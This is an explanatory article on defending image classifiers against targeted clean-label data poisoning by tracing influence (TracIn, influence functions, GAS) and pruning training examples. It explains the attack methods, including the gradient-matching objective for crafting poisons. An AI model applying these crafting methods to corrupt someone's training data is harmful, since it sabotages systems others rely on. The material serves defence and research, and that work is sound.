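# Influence-based data pruning against targeted data poisoning

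## What is a targeted poisoning attack, and what does the defender know?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. A targeted attack aims to make the model get one or a few chosen inputs wrong while working as well as before on everything else. Influence-based data pruning is a defence used after such an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed the error. The defender estimates how much each training example contributed to the error, deletes the examples with the highest estimates, and retrains the model on the rest.

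Attackers can poison training data because few developers make all of their own. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a spam filter to catch a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but can write to people inside the organisation that runs the filter, and some of these messages may end up in the filter's training set.

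### Training by gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written as θ. A training example z is an input with its label, such as a photograph and the word "frog". The loss L(z; θ) measures how badly the network does on z. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss, g(z; θ), lists the rate at which the loss would rise as each parameter rose. Moving the parameters a small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on z.

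Training consists of many such moves. At step t the training program takes a batch of b examples, averages their gradients and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z \in \text{batch}} g(z;\theta_{t-1})$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. A full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens of them. Each example contributes its own per-example gradient to the sum, so a defender can later try to work out how a single example affected the model. This requires the parameters from that point in training. A saved copy of them is a checkpoint. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) bases its defence on a series of checkpoints stored with the learning rates.

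Training can start from random parameters ("from scratch") or from a network already trained on other data ("fine-tuning"). The form of fine-tuning that needs the least computation changes only the last layer. Some attacks work in only one of these two settings.

### Targeted attacks and their relatives

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes targeted poisoning from two other kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so the victim can see the damage in any routine test. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples. The attacker later puts the same pattern, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, on any input they want the model to get wrong. This requires access to the input when the model is used. A targeted attacker doesn't need that access but has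 to choose the target in advance.

A routine test does little to reveal a targeted attack. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner and an attacker who wants one particular suitcase classified as safe. The scanner works normally until that suitcase arrives. The paper's experiments used ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer image network, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. A typical poisoning lowered clean accuracy from 92.25% to 92.12%.

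The crudest targeted attack adds the target itself to the training set with the wrong label. The network memorizes this example and later misclassifies the target. But anyone who reviews the labels can spot the error, such as a suitcase containing a weapon labeled "safe". In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead takes ordinary images from the class they want the network to assign to the target, and changes the pixels within a small limit. The labels remain correct, so a reviewer who sees a frog labeled "frog" has nothing to correct.

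### How correctly labelled images can cause an error

Shafahi and colleagues obtained this effect by feature collision. A network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in that feature space. The attacker alters a frog image so that it still looks like a frog but has nearly the same features as the target, such as an image of an aeroplane. When training moves the boundary to put the altered image on the frog side, the aeroplane also ends up on that side and is classified as a frog.

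In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues showed that a single poison was enough when only the last layer was trained. They made each of 1,099 dog and fish photographs the target in turn, and the attack succeeded every time. They note that the layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801), so it was bound to fit every example, including the poison. The attack is much harder when the whole network is trained, because the earlier layers adapt and move the poison's features away from the target's and back toward those of other images in its class. In that setting, the attack needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

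The convex-polytope attack of Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, so no single poison has to lie as close to the target as a collision requires. Zhu and colleagues prove that if, and only if, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that sum to one, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label. Not needing a collision leaves more room for error when the attacker does not know the victim's network. The attack succeeded on such unknown networks more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned.

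Witches' Brew, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, drops feature space and works on the gradients. If the attacker could insert the mislabelled target, training would follow that example's gradient and learn the error. Since reviewers would catch it, the attacker looks for correctly labelled images whose gradients point the same way. Write x* for the target, y′ for the wrong label and z₁ to z_P for the poisons. The attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels, within the limit, to raise the cosine

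$$\cos = \frac{\left\langle g(x^*,y';\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P} g(z_i;\theta)\right\rangle}{\left\lVert g(x^*,y';\theta)\right\rVert\ \left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{P} g(z_i;\theta)\right\rVert}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product and the double bars for length. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other.

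This works because a training step that moves the parameters by −η times the poisons' summed gradient changes the target's loss under the wrong label by approximately −η times the dot product in the numerator. When the dot product is positive, that loss falls, so the victim's own training teaches the model the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, the wrong-label loss keeps falling and the parameters approach a stationary point of it if the steps are small enough and the cosine between the target's gradient and the gradient of the whole training loss stays above some positive number. The attacker can't be sure that the cosine will stay positive, because they optimise it only for the parameters of a clean model, and the victim's training passes through many others. In the paper's measurements, the average cosine between the target's wrong-label gradient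 and the gradients of the training batches did stay positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

Gradient matching was a large advance when it appeared. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, it succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective in the same set-up. It also worked on ImageNet with 0.05% of the more than one million training images altered. On a stricter benchmark with smaller pixel changes, its success rate was 45%, and this fell to 8% when the victim used a quite different network design.

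The defender can use the formula too. Apart from the model's parameters, the target's gradient depends only on the target and the wrong label, and anyone who has observed the error knows both, because the wrong label is the model's output. The defender can compute that gradient and search the training set for examples whose gradients align with it. The influence score is built on the dot product between these gradients and the target's. This search doesn't match the attacker's objective perfectly, because the attacker aligns the sum of the poison gradients, so a single poison's gradient may point in a somewhat different direction. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, found that only a few of the Witches' Brew poisons cause the damage.

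### The defender's position

The defender has the full training set, including the poisons, and the trained model, which they can retrain. They have also seen at least one error that they believe an attack caused. Li and colleagues expect such errors to surface in use, as when a permission system gives administrator rights to a stranger, or in deliberate stress tests before release. They call one affected test input the unavoidable minimum. Tracing influence from a known poison instead of the target is not reliable. When they tried this on CIFAR-10, the attack was still at full strength after retraining, though the approach worked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

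The defender does not know which examples are poisons, how many there are or which attack produced them. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defense also uses no separate set of data known to be clean. Their attacker may know the clean training data and all the training settings except the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the batches.

This set-up assumes that an attacker caused the error, but models also make errors without being poisoned. The ResNet-18 that Geiping and colleagues trained on clean data had 92.25% accuracy, so it misclassified about one test image in thirteen. An observed error is a reason to investigate, but on its own it doesn't prove that the training data was poisoned.

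### Why outlier filters can miss the poisons

Cleaning the data before training would be simpler than waiting for an error. Many filters try to do this by removing examples that look unusual, often in feature space, and they work very well against some attacks. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared each training image with its 5,000 nearest neighbours in feature space and discarded it if its label was not the most common one among them. This removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. The poisons were easy to detect this way because the attack leaves an image labelled "frog" among aeroplanes. A filter that removed the images farthest from the centre of their class found only 395 of the 800, and a one-class support vector machine, a standard outlier detector, found 168.

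Poisons made by gradient matching need not be outliers in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found them distributed there much like clean images. When their outlier filter removed 500 images, 248 were poisons on average, compared with the 200 expected from random removal.

Li and colleagues report later results on the same attack, again with a ResNet-18. They measure precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and recall, the share of poisons that the method flags. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned, a filter based on the spectrum of the network's activations had a recall of 96.8% but a precision of only 1.4%, so it must have flagged about two thirds of the training set. On CIFAR-100, its recall was 35.2% and its precision 0.3%, hardly above the 0.25% that random flagging would give. A classifier that searches images for unnatural frequency patterns did much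 better on CIFAR-10, with a recall of 93.6% and a precision of 10.2%. These poisons are therefore detectable, but the classifier also flagged about nine clean images for every poison.

All such filters need a threshold, which Hammoudeh and Lowd regard as their common weakness. A strict threshold removes so much clean data that accuracy suffers, while a lenient one leaves enough poisons for the attack to still work. A defender who doesn't know the target has little basis for choosing the threshold. Knowing the target lets the defender ask which examples support a particular error, which is a narrower question than which examples look strange.

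### How much success varies between targets

Published success rates are usually averages over targets drawn at random. Geiping and colleagues used ten pairs of target and wrong label in most of their experiments, and cautioned that some images are easier to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation. They ran gradient matching against 100 aeroplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set, once with each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight models per attack. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the target receives the attacker's label, averaged 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

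Xu and colleagues can partly predict which targets are hard to attack without running an attack. They train 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and record how often, across all epochs, the models classify a given image correctly. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the aeroplanes classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those classified correctly least often. The models' confidence at the end of training would not have predicted this difference. In a comparison where "bird" was the wrong label, clean models finished with an average confidence above 99.8% in both groups, yet attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time in one and 90.5% in the other. Attacks on the ten hardest targets with 5% of the data poisoned succeeded about as often (72.5% of trials) as attacks on the ten easiest with 0.1% poisoned (70%).

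The 93.83% may include errors that no attacker caused. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong label, the clean model already gave the wrong label. Xu and colleagues exclude these when they compare wrong labels with one another, but apparently not from that figure. The score also separates extreme targets better than those in the middle. Over 200 randomly drawn aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144. The score failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, and in one comparison the targets it rated easy were the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models that had not learned the data well enough for their training history to be informative.

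The spread matters for defence because a defender starts only from an attack that worked. The errors a defender finds will therefore tend to involve targets that are easy to attack, and on CIFAR-10 those are often images that clean models also classify inconsistently. Removing every poison may not correct the prediction on such an image, because a model trained on clean data may also get it wrong. Tests of a pruning method should therefore report how clean models classify the same targets. Otherwise, a failure of the defence will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake.

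## How does a gradient dot product measure influence on the target?

The influence score applies the estimate behind gradient matching to one training example at a time. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example zᵢ's loss and g\* for the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label y′, both at the current parameters θ. A training step on zᵢ alone moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ, so

$$L(x^*,y';\,\theta-\eta g_i)\;\approx\;L(x^*,y';\,\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_*,g_i\rangle$$

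A positive dot product means the step made the wrong label more likely, and a negative one means the step made it less likely. The estimate ignores the curvature of the loss, which adds an error proportional to η², so it is most accurate for small steps.

### The sign convention

The sign of the score depends on which label is used to compute the target's gradient. Here it is always the wrong label that the model predicted, so training examples that pushed the model towards the error get positive scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same convention in their defence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also uses it, and in that paper a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

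Computing the target's gradient with its true label instead of the wrong one flips the sign of the score. In a two-class model, the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, so at any one checkpoint the whole ranking reverses and the examples most responsible for the error come last. With more classes, the reversal is only approximate. Published formulas also differ in whether they measure the effect of adding an example or of removing it, which flips the sign again. A defender who takes a score from a software library should check which label and which convention it uses before deleting anything, because with the wrong sign they would delete the examples that opposed the error.

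### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the estimate from a single step to all of training with a method called TracIn. It starts from an ideal version in which each training step uses one example and the target's loss is known before and after every step. An example's influence is the total fall in the target's loss over the steps that used that example. Because each step uses one example, the influences of all training examples add up exactly to the target's loss at the start of training minus its loss at the end.

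The ideal version requires the target to be known during training, whereas a defender learns of it afterwards. It also fails for batches, because a measured change in loss doesn't show how much each member of the batch contributed. The first-order estimate solves both problems. It needs only gradients, which the defender can compute later from saved parameters, and for a batch of b examples it is a sum with one term per example:

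$$\text{TracIn}(z_i)=\sum_{t:\,z_i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\big\langle g_*(\theta_{t-1}),\,g_i(\theta_{t-1})\big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the steps t whose batch Bₜ contained zᵢ. Garima and colleagues tested the estimate on a network with 240,000 parameters trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For 100 random test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the estimate for single steps, but it doesn't establish what would happen if an example had been missing from the start, because all later steps would then have begun from different parameters.

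Replaying every step is impractical for a long training run, so Garima and colleagues also propose TracInCP, which uses k saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\big\langle g_*(\theta_j),\,g_i(\theta_j)\big\rangle$$

This formula omits the factor 1/b, which is the same for every example and so does not affect the ranking. Its derivation assumes that training visits each example once between neighbouring checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant in between. It also uses the next checkpoint's parameters in place of those the model had when training visited the example. Garima and colleagues point out that the result can also be read as an estimate of the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, the formula can also score an example that was never in the training set.

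The influence estimate depends on which checkpoints are used. Near the end of training, the losses are flat and the gradients tiny, so late checkpoints add little. In the MNIST experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with full TracIn than the last one. Different checkpoints can also pick out different examples. On CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately changed, the 30th checkpoint ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs highly, while the 150th ranked trucks highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists reliance on a few checkpoints as a possible source of error.

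The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Many training programs use momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, or optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step. The parameters then no longer move exactly along the batch's gradient. Garima and colleagues expect TracInCP to keep its form in these cases, but they give no proof.

### The influence function: what if the example had been absent?

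TracIn estimates the effect each example had during training. A defender who plans to delete examples and retrain would rather know what the model would have been without them. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates this with a statistical tool from the 1970s.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give example zᵢ a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(zᵢ; θ) instead, and call the new minimum θ̂_ε. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

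$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,g_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

For a small ε the new minimum lies close to the old one. The gradient of R there is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + H(θ̂_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, which is the curvature of the loss. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, dropping terms of order ε² leaves

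$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\;\approx\;-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}g_i$$

In the average, each example has weight 1/n, so deleting zᵢ corresponds to ε = −1/n. This moves the parameters by H⁻¹gᵢ/n, and the target's wrong-label loss changes by the dot product of that movement with g\*:

$$L(x^*,y';\hat\theta_{-i})-L(x^*,y';\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,g_*^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

A positive value means that deleting the example would raise the loss on the wrong label, so the example had contributed to the error. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it measures the effect of adding weight to the example.

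The derivation requires the parameters to be at a true minimum, and the loss to be twice differentiable and strictly convex. A strictly convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, with one lowest point and upward curvature in every direction, so H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but deep networks do not, because their loss has many minima and can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists.

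Without H⁻¹, the formula reduces to the plain gradient dot product. The inverse Hessian accounts for how a change in the parameters would affect the loss on the other training examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would raise the loss on many of them, the loss curves steeply in that direction and deleting one example shifts the parameters only a little. If the move would barely affect their loss, the same gradient causes a larger shift. Koh and Liang illustrate the difference with a logistic regression that separates the digits 1 and 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label therefore appears to help the prediction and every other image appears to harm it, but the full formula shows that many images with the same label are harmful.

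Koh and Liang also used the influence function to trace an error back to known training examples. Their data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the retrained logistic regression then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. But when Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child at random, the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned contributed to the error, while the fourth counteracted it. This is close to the defender's task, but the model suits the theory and the responsible examples differ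 plainly from the rest of the data.

The influence function may be less suited to poisons, because they come in groups. Garima and colleagues object that deleting one of several near copies may have no effect, even when the copies together are influential. Similarly, an attack with 500 poisons can still succeed after any one is removed, so the true effect of deleting one poison may be close to zero even though the group caused the error. TracIn avoids this problem by crediting each copy for the training steps that used it.

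### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. Even for the MNIST network with 240,000 parameters, it has about 58 billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. Koh and Liang estimate the vector H⁻¹g\* by repeated multiplication, without forming the full matrix, and then take its dot product with each training gradient.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the Hessian itself. It ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. Inverting them separately gives the inverse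 of their product. K-FAC consists of these steps, and EK-FAC adds another pass over the training data to correct the strength of the curvature in each of the directions that K-FAC found.

TRAK, short for tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel, instead compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients. The matrix to invert is built from the compressed gradients, so it is small enough to invert directly. TRAK also averages over several separately trained models, so its scores depend less on the randomness in any one training run.

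### Do influence functions predict retraining?

Koh and Liang (2017) tested influence estimates directly by deleting a training example, retraining, and comparing the actual change in test loss with the predicted change. The two matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation was still 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger networks. For each test image, they deleted the 40 training examples with the highest influence, one at a time, and continued training from the final parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table lists networks from shallowest to deepest, with the correlation between predicted and actual changes for each. These networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

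| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. Training without weight decay lowered the small network's correlation on MNIST from 0.95 to 0.41, but several CIFAR-10 networks did better without it. The approximation of the inverse Hessian doesn't explain all of the error. On a tiny dataset where they could compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation still fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay.

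The CIFAR-10 columns are somewhat encouraging for a defender, because a misclassified target has a high loss under its true label, which makes it more like the images in the middle column than those on the right. But Basu and colleagues tested ordinary images, and each column uses only one image per network.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that the predictions fail but explain the failure differently. They break the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence function describes a small move from the final ones. Damping holds the parameters near their current values. If the model had not converged, retraining also keeps improving it for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The remaining two parts are approximation errors,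 one from treating the response as linear and the other from estimating the inverse Hessian. Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, these two errors were small compared with the other three parts.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the influence function accurately estimates something other than retraining, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the solution of

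$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta,x_k),f(\theta^s,x_k)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here θˢ stands for the trained parameters and f for the network's output. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, as measured by D. The second rewards a higher loss on zᵢ, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Together, the terms describe a model that unlearns one example but otherwise changes little. For a ResNet-20 on MNIST, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with this quantity but only 0.09 with retraining from the initial parameters. For a simple two-layer network, the correlations were 0.98 and −0.55.

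These retraining correlations are even lower than those of Basu and colleagues, perhaps partly because Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples at random for each network, whereas Basu and colleagues deleted the most influential ones. Removing most single examples has little effect, so the change after retraining is mainly noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiment on a small regression dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual effects of deleting one example was close to zero, but averaging over many random seeds raised it. The effect was therefore real but far smaller than the variation between training runs.

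The scores also vary between runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues measured how consistent the scores were across random seeds, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Influence functions reached 0.567, TracIn 0.564 and TRAK 0.736. Their own method, which tests whether an example's effect stands out from the randomness of training, reached 0.938. They were evaluating their own method, but the low figures for the older estimates agree with the other evidence.

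Pruning differs from both sides' tests. The defender retrains after deleting examples, so a match between the influence function and the proximal Bregman response function isn't enough to show that deletion will work. Bae and colleagues also found that the linear approximation became much worse as they removed more examples at once, and a defender may have to remove hundreds. However, the defender only needs the poisons to rank near the top, and doesn't need to forecast the target's loss after each deletion. A score can rank the poisons well even if it predicts the loss poorly, particularly when the poisons act as a group whose joint effect is much larger than the noise.

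Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking more recently in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models of the GPT-2 type on text with and without a given property, such as a grammatical construction. For test sentences that only the model trained on the full text got right, they checked whether influence scores ranked the sentences withheld from the other model near the top. This resembles pruning more than deleting single examples does, because a whole group of examples is responsible for the behaviour. The share of withheld sentences among the ten highest-ranked depended strongly on the property. It reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts.

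K-FAC gave the most consistent results, and gradient similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest influence method. Many of the examples that K-FAC ranked highly but that lacked the property were still related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". In a poisoning case, such examples would be clean data that a defender deletes by mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed, one model family and no poisoned data.

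The influence function therefore does not reliably predict the result of retraining a deep network, but its scores do carry information about which examples matter. A defender can suspect examples with high scores, but has to retrain without them to find out whether deleting them corrects the error.

### A worked example with four training examples

The plain dot product is easy to compute by hand in logistic regression with two weights and labels 0 and 1. The model gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), and the loss gradient for an example with input x and label y is (p − y)x.

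Suppose a trained model gives label 1 to the target (1, 1), whose true label is 0. The defender returns to an early checkpoint with weights (0, 0), where p is 0.5 for every input. The target's gradient under the wrong label is (0.5 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−0.5, −0.5). The training set contains one poison, A, and three clean examples.

| Example | Input | Label | Gradient | Dot product with the target's gradient |
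|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (poison) | (0.9, 1.1) | 1 | (−0.45, −0.55) | 0.5 |
| B (clean) | (3, −3) | 1 | (−1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| C (clean) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.375 |
| D (clean) | (4, −1) | 1 | (−2, 0.5) | 0.75 |

A scores positive because it is very close to the target and has the wrong label. C is also fairly close to the target but has label 0, so training on it counteracts the error. B's gradient is perpendicular to the target's, so training on B has no first-order effect on the target. If the target's gradient were computed with its true label, it would be (0.5, 0.5) and every non-zero score would change sign.

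An actual gradient step on A confirms the estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the score predicts that the target's wrong-label loss will fall by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The step moves the weights to (0.045, 0.055), which raises the target's θ·x from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6444, a drop of 0.0487. The drop is slightly smaller than predicted because the estimate ignores the loss's curvature.

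Including the inverse Hessian would change the ranking. With H computed from these four examples at the same weights, g\*ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is 1.44 for A, 1.23 for D, −0.96 for C and −1.05 for B. B and D are large inputs that lie mostly in one direction, and the loss has about six times as much curvature in that direction as in the perpendicular one. The correction shrinks the effect of gradients in the high-curvature direction, so A moves to the top. However, the weights (0, 0) are not a minimum, so these values illustrate the correction but do not predict the effect of retraining.

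The plain dot product has no such correction and ranks D, at 0.75, above A, at 0.5. This first-order ranking is correct, because a real step on D lowers the target's wrong-label loss by 0.0722, more than a step on A does. D is a correctly labelled example some distance from the target, but its gradient is nearly three times as long as A's. A defender who deleted only the highest-scoring example would remove D and leave the poison in the training set.

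## Why can clean examples outrank the poisons, and what corrects the ranking?

In the four-point example, the clean example D outranked the poison A only because D's gradient was longer. The cosine similarity with the target's gradient is 0.995 for A and 0.514 for D, so ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, puts A above D.

In logistic regression, an example's gradient is (p − y)x, the model's error times the input, so it can be long because either the error or the input is large. Every error in the four-point example had size 0.5, so D's gradient was longer only because its input was larger. Over a real training run, the errors can differ by several orders of magnitude, and these differences tend to lower the poisons' ranking.

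### How a low loss hides an example

Let q be the probability that the model gives to a training example's own label. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln q, and the size of the error is then

$$1-q \;=\; 1-e^{-L}\;\approx\;L\quad\text{for small }L$$

If a model gives an example's label a probability of 0.999, its error on that example is 0.001. If it gives a second example's label a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.4. When the two inputs are equally long, the second example's gradient is 400 times as long as the first's. Suppose the first example is a poison whose gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's gradient, and the second is a clean image whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with it. The clean image's dot product with the target's gradient is still about 22 times the poison's.

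Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It affects neural networks as well, because the chain rule splits every training gradient in the same way:

$$g_i = J_i^{\top}\,(p_i - e_{y_i})$$

Here pᵢ lists the probabilities the model gives to each class, and e has a 1 in the place of the example's label and 0 elsewhere. The matrix Jᵢ holds the rates at which the network's outputs change with each parameter. As the model learns the example, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the whole gradient gᵢ. TracIn, TracInCP and the influence function all multiply by gᵢ, so their scores for the example tend to shrink too. The inverse Hessian in the influence function doesn't correct this, because it multiplies every training gradient by the same matrix.

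For models with a single output, Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the lower an example's loss, the smaller the magnitude of the loss's derivative with respect to that output. The loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex, and either symmetric about zero or always falling as the output rises. If the loss always falls, an example with a lower loss must have a higher output, where strict convexity makes the curve flatter. The same argument applies to a symmetric loss on each side of zero.

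With more classes, the ordering has limited exceptions. In a ten-class model, the length of the bracket is always between about 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − q, so two examples with the same loss can differ by at most about a third in this factor. Jᵢ may add larger differences.

This matters only if the loss on poisons falls during training, and Hammoudeh and Lowd give two reasons to expect that it does. First, networks learn simple, consistent patterns early and become confident about them, and earlier studies had found that the loss on poisoned data often drops abruptly near the start of training. Second, the poisons in an attack resemble one another, so training on any of them lowers the loss on the rest. As a result, each poison has a small gradient and will receive a low score from any method that considers one gradient at a time.

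### Frogs, airplanes and handwritten zeros

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed an easy test to isolate the problem. They combined the 10,000 frog and airplane images from CIFAR-10's training set with 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". They then trained 30 ResNet-9 networks from different random starting parameters. The target in each case was a randomly chosen zero from the MNIST test set.

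The correct ranking is unusually clear here. Networks trained without the added zeros misclassified 47.5% of the digits, which is close to chance, so the frogs and airplanes together barely favoured either label. Networks trained with the zeros classified every test zero as an airplane. The 150 added zeros were therefore responsible, and a good influence score should rank them above all the frogs and airplanes.

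Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as a defender moves down the ranking and flags each example. The area is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean example. For a random ranking, it is roughly the share of poisons in the training set, here about 0.015. This measure suits the task better than overall accuracy, which would be above 98% for a method that flagged nothing.

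None of the standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros in its top five, though TracInCP did best. The influence function ranked frogs highest, even though frogs have the other label. During training, the zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of many clean images, and their typical gradient norm closely followed their loss.

The test also explains why the methods performed differently. The influence function uses only the final parameters, by which point the network has long since learned the zeros. TracIn and TracInCP also use earlier parameters, including some from before the zeros' loss had dropped, and they did up to ten times better. TracInCP beat TracIn, although TracIn follows the actual training steps more closely. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch alone, so TracIn assigned far more influence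 to zeros that happened to fall in an early batch, and two identical images could receive very different scores. TracInCP evaluates every example at every checkpoint, so batch order affects its scores only through the parameters.

### Gradient aggregated similarity

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length, which they call renormalisation. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

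$$\text{GAS}(z_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\frac{\big\langle g_*(\theta_j),\,g_i(\theta_j)\big\rangle}{\lVert g_*(\theta_j)\rVert\,\lVert g_i(\theta_j)\rVert}$$

This is TracInCP with cosine similarity instead of the dot product, again without the constant factor for batch size. An example's score now depends on the direction of its gradient at each checkpoint and on the learning rate.

Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient removes the penalty on low-loss examples. Dividing by the length of the target's gradient as well stops any one checkpoint from deciding the ranking. At a single checkpoint, the target's gradient is the same for every training example, so its length can't affect the ranking. But TracInCP sums over several checkpoints, and those with a long target gradient dominate the sum. The target's gradient tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters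 are still close to random, and at checkpoints where the model does not yet predict the wrong label. Renormalising therefore gives more weight to checkpoints where the model already makes the error confidently.

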